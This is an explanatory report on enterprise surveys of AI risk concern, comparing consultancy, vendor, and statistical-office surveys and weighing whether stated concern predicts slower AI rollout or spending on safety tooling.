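# What enterprise surveys of AI risk concern measure, and what they predict

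## Who surveys companies about AI risk, and what they ask

Managers and executives answer enterprise surveys of AI risk concern on behalf of their companies. The questions cover how much the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) worry the respondent, what keeps the company from using AI, and what the company does or plans to do with it. Consultancies, software vendors, insurers, business associations, statistical offices and central banks all run such surveys, and press releases and news stories often report the results as single percentages. The answers might help forecasters predict how fast companies will adopt AI and how much they will spend on safety tooling, meaning products and services that test, monitor, secure, govern or audit AI systems.

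In November 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that 87 per cent of 3,600 business decision-makers think their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control its use of AI. The figure would show that nearly nine in ten companies have weak controls and want stronger ones only if several assumptions held. The respondents may not represent companies in general, since they all worked at firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even within that group, the share was 90 per cent at firms below $5 billion and 70 per cent at firms above it. They were also managers describing their own teams, who may not know what AI the rest of their company runs. It is doubtful that "better" meant "stricter", because 87 per cent also said that AI projects need faster authorisation if the company is to stay competitive, and 91 per cent of those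 people wanted more effective approval and control. Some of them may simply want a quicker process. An opinion question also cannot establish whether respondents have a budget for better controls and the will to spend it.

### The families of survey

Consultancies produce many of the best-known figures. McKinsey runs two relevant surveys with quite different respondents. *State of AI trust in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) covers responsible AI (RAI), the business term for policies, roles and controls meant to keep AI use safe, lawful and fair. Its respondents came from about 500 organisations and had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes McKinsey's broader annual survey, which had 1,719 participants in 97 countries, from chief executives to staff who manage nobody.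 To adjust for uneven response rates, McKinsey weights each answer by the contribution of the respondent's country to world GDP. This corrects the balance between countries, but not between large and small companies or between enthusiasts and everyone else.

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and KPMG, an accounting and advisory firm, survey more senior people. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives, in 16 markets at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on KPMG's survey of 400 chief executives of large US companies. KPMG also surveys senior leaders every quarter, which the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive covered in early 2026. All these firms sell advice on AI, so they have a stake in the answers.

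Software vendors tend to hire research companies to run their surveys. IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, sponsored (paid for and published) two surveys in 2026. In one, the polling company Censuswide spent eleven days questioning 3,221 executives at organisations with 1,000 or more employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, cautions that the results are executives' own reports, not an independent audit of failures. In the other, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for some part of their company's AI work, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026).

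The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, and insurers such as Allianz ask managers and specialists to rank dangers of every sort, including AI, war, cyber attacks and natural disasters. The rankings are relative, so AI can move up because concern about another danger has fallen.

Business associations survey their members and contacts. The Conference Board, a research organisation that large companies fund through membership, has asked executives and workers about AI. *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks* (Beasley, Branson and Pagach), from the accountants' body AICPA-CIMA and North Carolina State University, draws on 1,735 responses collected in the autumn of 2025. The sample reflects the accounting connection, with chief financial officers making up 20 per cent and controllers, who run a company's accounts, another 15 per cent.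 Chief risk officers and chief technology officers made up about 1 per cent each. A third of the organisations had revenues under $10 million, and charities, government agencies and universities also took part.

Statistical offices have no product to sell and can reach companies that consultancies would not contact. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, compiles yearly figures on AI use from national surveys of enterprises with ten or more employees. The US Census Bureau asks employers about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) summarises the survey's latest detailed round. Central banks question the same executives every month, mostly about sales, prices and hiring. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs one of these panels, the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU). *Monitoring AI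 Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the BTOS and the SBU.

| Survey, and who describes it | What the sponsor sells or does | Who answers | Responses | Dates | Kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI controls survey, Pogorelec | IT consulting (the chief executive of Avanade comments on the results) | Decision-makers at firms with over $500 million in revenue | 3,600 | Published November 2026 | Concern, barrier |
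| IBM with Censuswide, Nordqvist | AI software and consulting | Executives at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | 3,221 | 14–24 September 2026 | Incidents and responses to them |
| IBM with Oxford Economics, EconoTimes | AI software and consulting | Senior executives with AI duties | 1,667 | April–June 2026 | Use, barrier |
| AI Trust Maturity Survey, McKinsey | Management consulting | People responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment | About 500 | December 2025–January 2026 | Concern, barrier |
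| State of AI, Tinkoff and colleagues | Management consulting | Staff at all levels | 1,719 | 4 May–8 June 2026 | Use, plan, risks under mitigation |
| AI Radar, BCG | Management consulting | Executives at firms with at least $100 million in revenue | 2,360 | Published January 2026 | Concern, plan |
| US CEO Outlook, Lichtenberg | Audit, tax and advisory work (KPMG) | Chief executives of large US companies | 400 | Published October 2026 | Concern, barrier, plan |
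| AICPA-CIMA and NC State, Beasley and colleagues | Professional body; university | Executives, many of them in finance | 1,735 | Autumn 2025 | Concern |
| BTOS, Allen | Official statistics (Census Bureau) | US employers of all sizes | About 20,000 per round | Every two weeks | Use, plan, barrier |
| SBU, Allen | Central banking (Atlanta Fed) | Senior executives at US firms | 1,032 | November 2025 | Use, plan |

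The number of responses is a poor guide to a survey's quality, which depends more on the sampling frame, the list of companies or people from which the survey team picks respondents. The Census Bureau uses a government register of businesses, whereas a commercial polling company usually uses people who have agreed to take surveys. As the last column shows, the two surveys with the most carefully built samples, the BTOS and the SBU, do not ask companies in general how worried they are about AI. The surveys that do ask have samples of large companies, finance staff, or people whose job is AI.

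### Four kinds of question

A *concern question* asks whether a risk worries the respondent or is relevant to the company. Beasley and colleagues asked "To what extent are generative AI technologies viewed as a top risk" for the organisation, and offered four answers: a top-10 risk, a top concern outside the top 10, an entry in the company's risk register that is not a top risk, or a risk of no importance to the organisation. BCG asked executives for "the top three risks you are most concerned about" with AI. Respondents to the Beasley survey could report little concern, whereas BCG asked even barely worried executives to name three risks. BCG's percentages therefore rank the concerns against one another but give little information about how strong any of them is.

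Some sponsors also ask what companies are doing about the risks. McKinsey asked which risks respondents consider relevant and which ones their organisation is actively working to reduce. The *mitigation gap* is the difference between the share of respondents who consider a risk relevant and the share whose organisation is working to reduce it.

A *barrier question* asks what stops or slows a company's use of AI. For example, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) asks businesses that did not say they expect to use AI, "Why does this business not plan to use Artificial Intelligence" in the next six months? Respondents can select any number of reasons, including cost, immature technology, a shortage of skills, "Concerns about privacy/security", "Concerns about bias", legal restrictions, and AI not being applicable to the business. McKinsey's barrier question is about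 obstacles to fully scaling AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. Privacy worries at a plumbing firm that has never tried AI and security worries at a bank already using agents can therefore both be reported as barriers, even though the two companies answered different questions.

In a *plan question*, the sponsor asks what the company expects to do within a stated period. The Census Bureau asks "During the next six months, do you think this business will be using" AI in any of its business functions, and companies can answer yes, no or do not know. BCG asks, "How much do you expect your organization to invest in AI in 2026?" A plan question with a date and a yes-or-no answer is especially useful to a forecaster because someone can later check the answer.

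A *use question* is about what has already happened. The Census Bureau names a two-week period and asks "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" This wording replaced a narrower one in November 2025. Below the question, the bureau gives examples of AI, such as machine learning and voice recognition, and defines AI as computer systems and software that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence.

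The same group of people can produce very different percentages depending on the kind of question. Among the 3,600 decision-makers in the survey that Pogorelec reported, 87 per cent wanted better approval and control of AI, while 36 per cent put security, governance or regulatory concerns among the biggest barriers to their company becoming an AI leader. The 36 per cent figure is the better starting point for understanding what holds deployment back, although becoming an AI leader involves much more than using AI.

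### What "AI risk" covers

"AI risk" means different things in different surveys. Tinkoff and colleagues gave respondents one of the longer lists, with fifteen risks that a company might be working to reduce. It includes everyday problems for companies that use AI, such as inaccurate output, breaches of personal privacy, unauthorised or unintended actions by an AI system, decisions that nobody can explain, and unfair treatment of people. It also covers the legal risks of regulatory compliance and intellectual property infringement, as well as harm to reputation, displacement of workers and environmental impact.

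Cyber attack, a frequent answer, can refer to attacks by criminals using AI or to the dangers of a company's own AI agents, and the difference matters for forecasting. Lichtenberg reports that the chief executives in the KPMG survey cited AI-powered deception and AI-assisted malware as reasons to spend more on cyber security, and also cited the data and privacy risks of deploying AI agents. A company can avoid the dangers of its own agents by not deploying them. Criminals with AI will attack it whether or not it uses AI, so fear of them is no reason to adopt AI more slowly and may be a reason to buy it for defence.

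Some surveys count having too little AI as a risk. Beasley and colleagues asked how much organisations worry that competitors are getting more out of generative AI than they are. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, reported that miscalculated AI strategy and displacement by competitors who use AI were new to the top five of its quarterly list of emerging risks. An executive who worries about displacement has a motive to deploy AI faster. A rise in "AI risk concern" that combines such answers with fears about data leaks could therefore accompany either faster or slower deployment.

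Other sponsors broaden "AI risk" to include concerns related to their respondents' work. In Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026), finance chiefs were most concerned about uncertain costs, transparency and risk management. EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and emphasised reputation, cyber security and "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by staff without their employer's approval. Surveys differ in whether they treat job losses as a risk. McKinsey lists worker displacement as a risk to reduce, while KPMG asked chief executives about AI-related staff cuts as part of their workforce strategy.

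Catastrophic risks rarely appear in these questionnaires. McKinsey's list of risks includes physical safety, national security and political stability, but not AI escaping human control on a large scale or threatening human survival. BCG reports "Lack of control or understanding of AI decisions" among the leading worries, but its survey is about investment and returns, so executives probably take the phrase to mean a system in their own company whose output they cannot explain or correct. A high figure on such an item is weak evidence that business leaders share the fears of researchers who study catastrophic risk.

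### How the Census Bureau runs the BTOS

Much of this report's later evidence on deployment comes from the BTOS. Every year the Census Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses for the survey from its Business Register. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) defines eligible businesses as employers with receipts of $1,000 or more, in nearly every industry. The exclusions include farms, railways, religious organisations, private households and public administration. The bureau takes the same proportion of businesses from each combination of sector and state. It drew the sample for July 2025 to July 2026 from the 2023 register, so that sample excluded businesses founded after 2023.

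Staff then split the sample into six panels of about 200,000 businesses each and contact one panel every two weeks. The cycle restarts after twelve weeks, and each business receives four or five requests before a new sample replaces the old one. This schedule helps researchers compare plans with outcomes, because a business that states what it expects to do over the next six months will, if it keeps answering, report its actual use 24 weeks later.

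Participation is voluntary. Businesses receive a letter or email with a link to an online form, which takes the average respondent about nine minutes, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). Around one business in ten replies, which gives the roughly 20,000 responses per round that Allen reports. From November 2025 to February 2026, the bureau added a longer set of AI questions and pooled the answers from all six panels. Bonney and colleagues count about 117,000 businesses in total. This AI supplement covered use in 15 business functions, from finance to research, and changes such as staff training. It also included the barrier question, according to Grundy and Breaux's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

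Nine in ten businesses do not respond, so the bureau weights the replies it receives to represent the rest. If 1,000 small businesses in one state receive the questionnaire, all with equal weight, and 100 reply, each reply counts for ten. The bureau makes this adjustment within cells of state and size, then a similar one within cells of sector and size. A published percentage is the summed weight of the businesses that chose an answer, divided by the summed weight of all the businesses that answered the question. "Do not know" counts as an answer, and Allen found that about 10 to 11 per cent of respondents chose it in late 2025, so the businesses that did not say yes to AI use include some that answered "Do not know".

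The weights correct for imbalances in state, sector and size, although they divide size into only three classes (up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more). They cannot correct for differences in attitude, so the results will overrepresent businesses interested in AI if those businesses are more likely to open the email than similar ones that are not interested. The Census Bureau's published margins of error do not account for this bias either, because they measure only random sampling error.

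### The Survey of Business Uncertainty and its sister panels

The Atlanta Fed runs a narrower survey but knows more about who answers it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) describes how recruiters find executives through public and commercial sources, telephone them to confirm their position and company, and add them to a panel that answers online every month. About 1,000 people respond each month, and 70 per cent of respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The bank does not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues consider this a strength because payment attracts impostors, and they cite research that found impostor shares as high as 80 per cent in paid online surveys of narrow groups. The same concern applies to any commercial poll that pays people to answer as executives, though 80 per cent is the highest share found and does not estimate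 the share in any survey in the table.

In November 2025 the panel answered special questions on AI. Executives selected the technologies their firm was using from a list of seven, which included text generation with large language models, machine learning for data processing, robotics and "other". They also answered questions about AI's effects on their firm's employment and productivity over the past three years and the effects they expected over the next three. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia put parallel questions to their own panels between November 2025 and January 2026, which brought the total to nearly 6,000 firms. None of the questions were about worry over AI.

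The SBU panel leans heavily towards large firms. Companies with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 per cent of US firms and employ 56.2 per cent of the workers, by Allen's figures. They supplied 27.4 per cent of the SBU's answers on AI but only 2.2 per cent of the BTOS's. This suits the Atlanta Fed's main result, an *employment-weighted* average that counts each company in proportion to its employees. The headline BTOS figure is *firm-weighted*, so each company counts once. If one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each do not, the firm-weighted rate of AI use is 10 per cent and the employment-weighted rate is 91 per cent.

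## The view that concern predicts slower rollout and demand for safeguards

Consultancies, market analysts and investors often take high levels of concern as a sign that companies will hold AI back until they can trust it, and will pay for whatever lets them go ahead. In *The AI trust dividend*, Bates and Henderson (2026), partners at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, argue that most organisations can build AI systems easily enough but struggle to get them approved, persuade employees to use them and win over customers. They say organisations with high trust clear these hurdles in weeks, while others take months or never clear them.

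Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) wrote in *Assuring growth* that businesses will hesitate to adopt AI they cannot rely on, and that this creates demand for "AI assurance technology", meaning tools to align, secure, audit and manage AI systems and to identify AI-generated content. They cite a model by the investor Juniper Ventures in which the market grows from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, which would require it to more than double every year on average.

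### McKinsey's evidence

McKinsey's 2026 AI Trust Maturity Survey of specialists in AI governance, risk and investment provides some of the strongest figures for this view. Nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling AI agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations. McKinsey concludes that companies find it easier to experiment with agents than to feel confident that they can deploy them safely. However, in its chart caption, McKinsey calls security and risk the "most frequently cited obstacle", which suggests that respondents could choose several. If so, security was not necessarily the biggest obstacle at two-thirds of the organisations.

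Seventy-four per cent of respondents considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72 per cent said the same of cybersecurity. Almost every type of risk had a mitigation gap, which was especially wide for intellectual property infringement and personal privacy.

McKinsey attributes the gap to companies noticing risks faster than they put controls, processes and tools in place. Two other results support that explanation. Only about 30 per cent of organisations reached level three or higher, on a four-level scale of RAI maturity, in strategy, governance or controls on agents. The share reporting AI incidents held steady at roughly 8 per cent, but almost 60 per cent of respondents at those organisations rated the response as no better than satisfactory. The gap could also exist because some companies consider a risk relevant but decide that it is too small to justify the cost of reducing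 it.

McKinsey also argues that safeguards pay for themselves. Organisations that invested $25 million or more in RAI were far more likely to say that AI had affected their earnings before interest and taxes by more than 5 per cent. McKinsey says this is because trust lets a company build AI into its core work and keep it there. But the companies that can spend $25 million on RAI are mostly large and already have extensive AI programmes, which could raise both RAI spending and earnings.

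McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the previous wave of the survey, which covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. Among companies that had made such investments, 42 per cent reported greater efficiency and lower costs, and 34 per cent reported more consumer trust. Only 22 per cent reported fewer AI incidents, although preventing incidents is the most direct purpose of a safeguard.

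### The expected-loss argument

The economic reasoning behind this view is that a company deploys an AI system when the expected benefit exceeds the cost plus the expected loss from failures. If B is the yearly benefit, C the yearly cost, p the chance of a serious incident during the year and D the damage it would do, the company deploys when

B > C + p × D

A worried company has a higher estimate of p or D, so fewer of its projects pass the test. It should also be willing to pay for any safeguard that lowers p or D by enough to justify the price.

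Suppose an insurer is considering an AI agent that settles small claims. The agent would bring in $1 million a year and cost $600,000 to run, and a serious incident would cost $5 million. A monitoring tool priced at $120,000 a year would cut the chance of an incident by 60 per cent. The right decision depends on how likely the insurer thinks an incident is.

| Estimated chance of an incident | Expected loss without the tool | Yearly result without the tool | Yearly result with the tool | Best decision |
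|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100,000 | +$300,000 | +$240,000 | Deploy without the tool |
| 5% | $250,000 | +$150,000 | +$180,000 | Deploy with the tool |
| 10% | $500,000 | −$100,000 | +$80,000 | Deploy only with the tool |
| 20% | $1,000,000 | −$600,000 | −$120,000 | Do not deploy |

PwC and McKinsey have something like the 10 per cent case in mind, in which the insurer is too concerned to deploy the agent without a safeguard but will deploy it with one. At 5 per cent, concern leads the insurer to buy the tool but doesn't delay the agent. At 20 per cent, the insurer would gain nothing by deploying the agent even if the tool were free, so it doesn't buy the tool either. Demand for safeguards can therefore rise with concern up to a point and then fall. A forecaster who knows only that 74 per cent of respondents call a risk highly relevant cannot tell which row their companies are in.

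Insurance appeals to companies for a similar reason, since it moves part of the loss to an insurer. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey by the Geneva Association, an international association of insurers, of 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies already using generative AI. More than 90 per cent wanted cover for its risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Demand was higher among frequent users and companies that had suffered severe failures, but frequent minor failures did not necessarily raise it. This fits the expected-loss argument, because heavy use raises the chance of an incident, and companies that have had a severe failure know how much damage one can do.

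### How a forecast gets from worry to dollars

McKinsey's *Securing the agentic enterprise* (March 2026) is a forecast for sellers of cyber security products, based partly on a survey of their customers. It reports that buyers expect their use of AI agents to double within three years. More than 75 per cent want protection against manipulated inputs to their AI systems, and roughly 30 per cent lack confidence in their current vendors' ability to handle AI risks. Chief information security officers want vendors to supply the tools to close this gap, and do not expect to close it with custom-built ones.

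McKinsey uses the survey, expert interviews and other research to translate these wishes into budget shares. It expects security budgets to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year for three years, while the share for AI rises from about 4 per cent to 15 per cent. A company that now spends $100 on security, $4 of it on AI, would in three years spend about $108, with $16 going to AI. Its other security spending would fall from $96 to about $92. More than a third of the increase in AI spending would come from cuts to other security spending, so vendors could sell many more AI safeguards without customers spending much more on security overall.

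McKinsey puts the market at $220 billion. If the budget shares held across all of it, AI security would be worth about $9 billion today. In three years it would be worth about $36 billion if the market grew as slowly as the budgets, or about $48 billion if it grew by roughly 13 per cent a year, as McKinsey expects. McKinsey also expects departments other than security to pay for more protection, and their spending would have to account for most of the difference between the two growth rates.

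It is also unclear how much of this money would go to safety tooling. *Securing the agentic enterprise* refers to spending on "AI solutions", which could include AI that does the work of security analysts. McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* summarises the same forecast but describes the 15 per cent as technology built to manage AI agents. Only this narrower definition would be relevant to a seller of safeguards for AI.

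An earlier case shows that estimates of need can far exceed purchases. McKinsey's *New survey reveals $2 trillion market opportunity for cybersecurity technology* drew on a survey of 4,000 midsized companies when organisations worldwide were spending around $150 billion a year on cybersecurity. The market has since reached $220 billion. The $2 trillion figure would have been a poor guide to sales, although it isn't a failed forecast, because an "opportunity" has no deadline.

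Other analysts put the market at very different sizes. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that companies would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027, with nearly half of each total in a category called "other". The 2026 total included $275 million for AI governance platforms, which help companies keep track of their AI systems and enforce rules on them. Six months earlier, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) had put spending on AI governance at $492 million for the same year and more than $1 billion by 2030. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* predicts $15.8 billion by 2030 for off-the-shelf governance software. The categories probably differ, but the roughly fifteenfold gap between the 2030 forecasts makes it hard to predict how much companies will spend at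 a given level of concern.

### Four premises

A concern figure predicts sales of safety tooling only if four things are true: respondents know their company's risks, they are worried enough to change decisions, the company sets aside money to address the risks, and it spends that money on outside tools. If 70 per cent of the companies remaining at each step met the condition, only 24 per cent of worried companies would buy a tool. The prediction of slower rollout needs only the first two conditions.

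**Respondents know their company's risks.** McKinsey surveyed people who work in AI governance, risk or investment, so they should know. But only about 8 per cent of organisations reported incidents, so most respondents had no recent AI failure of their own to learn from. Evidence for the premise would be that the companies reporting the most concern later had the most incidents, as measured by insurance claims or regulators' records. The premise would be weaker if two well-placed people at the same company, questioned separately, often disagreed about its main risks. A researcher could also test it by comparing what firms believe about their insurance with the wording of their policies. In the survey that Jia and colleagues report, more than 60 per cent of medium-sized and large firms believed that they already had cover for generative AI risks.

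**The worry is large enough to change decisions.** Good evidence for this premise would be company approval records showing projects that stalled in a risk review and went ahead once the company had added a control. It would also help to find that, among similar companies, the more worried ones deployed later or gave their agents less freedom. The premise would fail if companies that called security a barrier later scaled agents as fast as the rest. A different McKinsey survey, of thousands of business leaders, already provides some evidence against it. SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem* (2026) reports that these leaders blamed poor change management and departments that work in isolation for holding back agents. Specialists in AI risk may simply notice risk barriers more than general managers do.

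This view assumes that companies that worry more about AI go on to spend more on safeguards. KPMG's *Is a Cybersecurity Boom on the Horizon?* (2025) found that 99 per cent of the security leaders surveyed planned to increase their cyber security budgets over the next two to three years. Because nearly all of them gave the same answer, the survey cannot show whether worried companies spend more than others. Testing this assumption would require data on how worried each company was and how much its spending on AI safeguards rose afterwards. A BCG survey (2025) gives some reason for doubt, since 53 per cent of executives ranked AI-driven cyber threats among their top three risks, while 5 per cent of companies reported a significant budget increase because of AI attacks. Stated willingness to pay is not a budget either, and Jia and colleagues call their own result "surprisingly high" and advise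 caution.

Growth in spending on safeguards would not be enough to show that concern predicts demand for them, because companies also buy safeguards when the law requires them to. Gartner attributes much of the demand for governance platforms to regulation, which it expects to cover 75 per cent of the world's economies by 2030. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways want the British government to introduce mandatory standards partly because these would create demand for assurance technology. If spending rose mainly where new rules took effect, and rose equally at worried and unworried companies, legislation would be a better predictor of spending than concern surveys.

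A large RAI budget does not imply large purchases from vendors, because a company can also spend the money on staff, training, lawyers or software that it writes itself. McKinsey counted all of these except training as RAI investment in the earlier wave of its trust survey. In the 2026 wave, nearly 60 per cent of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to RAI, and McKinsey warns that companies cannot "buy and install" the necessary capabilities. Vendors' sales figures and companies' purchasing records would show how much of the money goes to outside tools.

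The evidence that companies prefer to buy their security software rather than build it is stronger. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 302 CISOs, in which 63 per cent used AI security tools from established platform companies such as Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, 29 per cent used tools from specialist start-ups, and 19 per cent built their own on top of an AI model. Most of these tools use AI for defence, so the survey is only indirect evidence about products that make AI itself safer. Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms by adding AI features to products that companies already own. An investor in a specialist start-up could therefore be right about the demand for safeguards, but most of the sales could still go to large vendors such as Microsoft.

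## The view that the figures say more about sponsors and respondents than about risk

Sceptics think these surveys are too weak to support forecasts of sales or deployment. They point out that many sponsors sell remedies for the concerns they report, that respondents can say anything without consequence, and that some answers may be false. Sponsors' influence shows most in the headline percentages, while false answers distort dollar estimates the most.

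### Sponsors that sell the remedy

A company can use a survey of risk concern to promote its own product. Darktrace, a British cybersecurity company, worked with a firm called AimPoint Group to survey 1,540 security leaders and staff online in October and November 2025. Darktrace's *Over Three-Quarters of Security Professionals Concerned About AI Agent Risk* (2026), a press release issued on 3 February, reported that 76 per cent worried about the security implications of bringing AI agents into their organisation, and that 47 per cent of security executives were very or extremely concerned. The release also introduced a product for watching and controlling AI tools and agents, "in response to the trends reflected in the survey's findings". Darktrace cited the 76 per cent figure again in a separate release about the product that day. The company probably began work on the product well before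 the survey closed in November, so the survey looks more like support for the launch than the reason for it.

By March, the reported share of security professionals concerned about AI agents had risen to 92 per cent in Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), an article based on the same survey. The article does not explain the difference from 76 per cent. The figures could come from two questions, or from one question with two cut-offs. Suppose respondents chose from five answers between "not at all concerned" and "extremely concerned". Counting everyone except the "not at all" group would give the highest percentage, and counting only the top two answers would give the lowest, so 92, 76 and 47 per cent could all describe much the same opinions. The methodology page, Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), breaks the sample down by role, company size and country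 but gives neither the wording of the questions nor the scale. A forecaster would want the figure with the strictest cut-off, because slight concern seldom changes what a company buys.

The March article also advised companies to monitor the prompts people and agents give to AI systems, secure their agents' identities, and find AI tools that staff use without approval. Darktrace's new product does all of these things.

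Other outlets then repeated the figure with less of its context. MSSP Alert's *New Darktrace Tool Shows Enterprises How AI Operates, Interacts in Their Environments* covered the survey and the product in one story and described the respondents as more than 1,500 chief information security officers (CISOs). By Darktrace's own breakdown, only 29 per cent were CISOs, chief information officers or security executives. In May the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, republished the Darktrace article that has the 92 per cent figure in its title, but without the paragraph promoting the company's technology. The republished version credits Darktrace, but a reader would see less of the company's commercial interest.

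Vistra, which helps companies set up and run operations abroad, surveyed executives about business risks. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Anxiety Deemed Top Business Risk in 2026* reported that 50 per cent of the US executives in the survey ranked AI implementation as a top risk, against 48 per cent for an economic slowdown and 43 per cent for supply chain disruption. Respondents could evidently name more than one top risk, since the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The article gives no sample size. Even with 500 respondents, the margin of error on each figure would be about four points, twice AI's two-point lead over an economic slowdown.

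"Anxiety" is also a misleading word for this result. Jim Lee, a Vistra executive, said businesses see falling behind in AI as a greater threat than an economic slowdown. Eighty-five per cent of respondents called AI implementation a main driver of growth, and 45 per cent said they would leave a company that lagged significantly in adopting it. Worry about falling behind is a reason to deploy AI faster. Another Vistra executive used the survey to argue that companies need to move people, capital and operations across borders efficiently, and Vistra sells services that help companies do this.

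A sponsor can get a convenient figure without falsifying anything, because it chooses the topic, the respondents, the cut-off for "concerned" and the result that goes in the title. But a motive does not show that the answers would have been different under another sponsor, and neither Darktrace nor Vistra published a comparison that could test this. A researcher could make one by naming the sponsor to a random half of the respondents, or by having a university put the same questions to similar people. The bias could raise or lower the reported level of concern, since a company that sells AI agents would rather report that customers trust them.

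### Answers that cost nothing

An executive faces no consequences for ticking either "very concerned" or "not concerned". In the earlier example of the insurer, a manager who put the chance of a serious incident at 2 per cent and one who put it at 10 per cent could both honestly say they were concerned, although only the second should buy the monitoring tool.

Companies hurry despite their concern about AI risk. In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 85 per cent of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting of AI, and 45 per cent of technology executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the previous twelve months. The word "exhaustive" makes the first figure less alarming, because a sensible manager might vet a system carefully but not exhaustively.

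Darktrace's survey offers a better test. Only 37 per cent of respondents said that their organisation had a formal policy for deploying AI securely, down eight points from the year before, and 52 per cent said that theirs was still discussing one. Even if every respondent with a policy was worried about agents, about half of the worried respondents would still work somewhere without one. This supports the sceptics, because writing a policy takes little more than staff time. However, many of the respondents were analysts, engineers and team leads who don't decide company policy, and some may worry about agents because their employer has no rules for using them.

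Respondents also tend to give answers that flatter themselves or their company, which survey researchers call *social desirability bias*. With AI, this bias can push answers in two directions. A head of security who expressed no concern about AI agents would seem careless, while a chief executive who expressed no enthusiasm for AI would seem out of date and might have to defend large investments in it. The safe answer for both is that AI is a serious risk and a great opportunity. Darktrace's respondents said something similar, with 76 per cent worried about agents and 96 per cent saying that AI significantly improves the speed and efficiency of their work, though they may well have meant both.

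Allen suggests that the pressure on people reporting AI use has reversed. Soon after generative AI became popular, companies were still assessing its security, so employees and managers may have been reluctant to admit using it. More recently, senior leaders may have felt pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Allen presents this as a possibility that needs more research, and discusses only AI use, not worry about AI. Reports of worry may have changed in the opposite direction, but that is a guess.

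One EY survey included a question that respondents could not answer well just by picking the flattering option. According to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, executives at large companies said they had put an average of seven out of ten responsible AI measures in place, and fewer than 2 per cent said they had no plans to implement the measures they lacked. But when EY asked them to match the right controls to five AI risks, only 12 per cent got all five right. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11 per cent. The contrast is partly due to strict marking. Someone with a 65 per cent chance of getting each risk right would get all five right about 12 per cent of the time (0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12), so the typical executive may have known a fair amount.

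Respondents' wish to look good can also create links between their answers. EY's *companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025) reported that respondents with real-time monitoring of AI were 34 per cent more likely to see improved revenue growth. Each executive described both the monitoring and the growth at their own company. If some executives present everything about their company favourably and others are more critical, good governance will appear alongside good results even if monitoring has no effect on revenue. EY sells assurance and consulting services, so its commercial interest would favour the same finding as its respondents' wish to look good.

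### Fabricated answers

Some survey answers come from people who are not who they claim to be. In April 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against eight people over work at two market research companies, Op4G and Slice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* describes how the companies allegedly paid recruits, called "ants", to pose as genuine survey takers. The defendants allegedly told the ants how long to spend on each survey and how to answer the screener questions that determine who qualifies, and encouraged them to hide their locations with virtual private networks.

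At least four defendants have since pleaded guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* said in March 2026 that about 90 per cent of the two companies' revenue in more recent years came from false data. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026) reported another guilty plea in August and at least 64 alleged victims, including Google and several universities.

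The prosecutors did not mention any survey about AI risk in their announcements, but these surveys often need respondents who are hard to find, such as CISOs at companies with thousands of employees. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) explains that Op4G's founders turned to fabrication partly because some projects needed hard-to-find respondents. Coached answers to a screener would get an impostor into an AI risk survey as easily as into any other.

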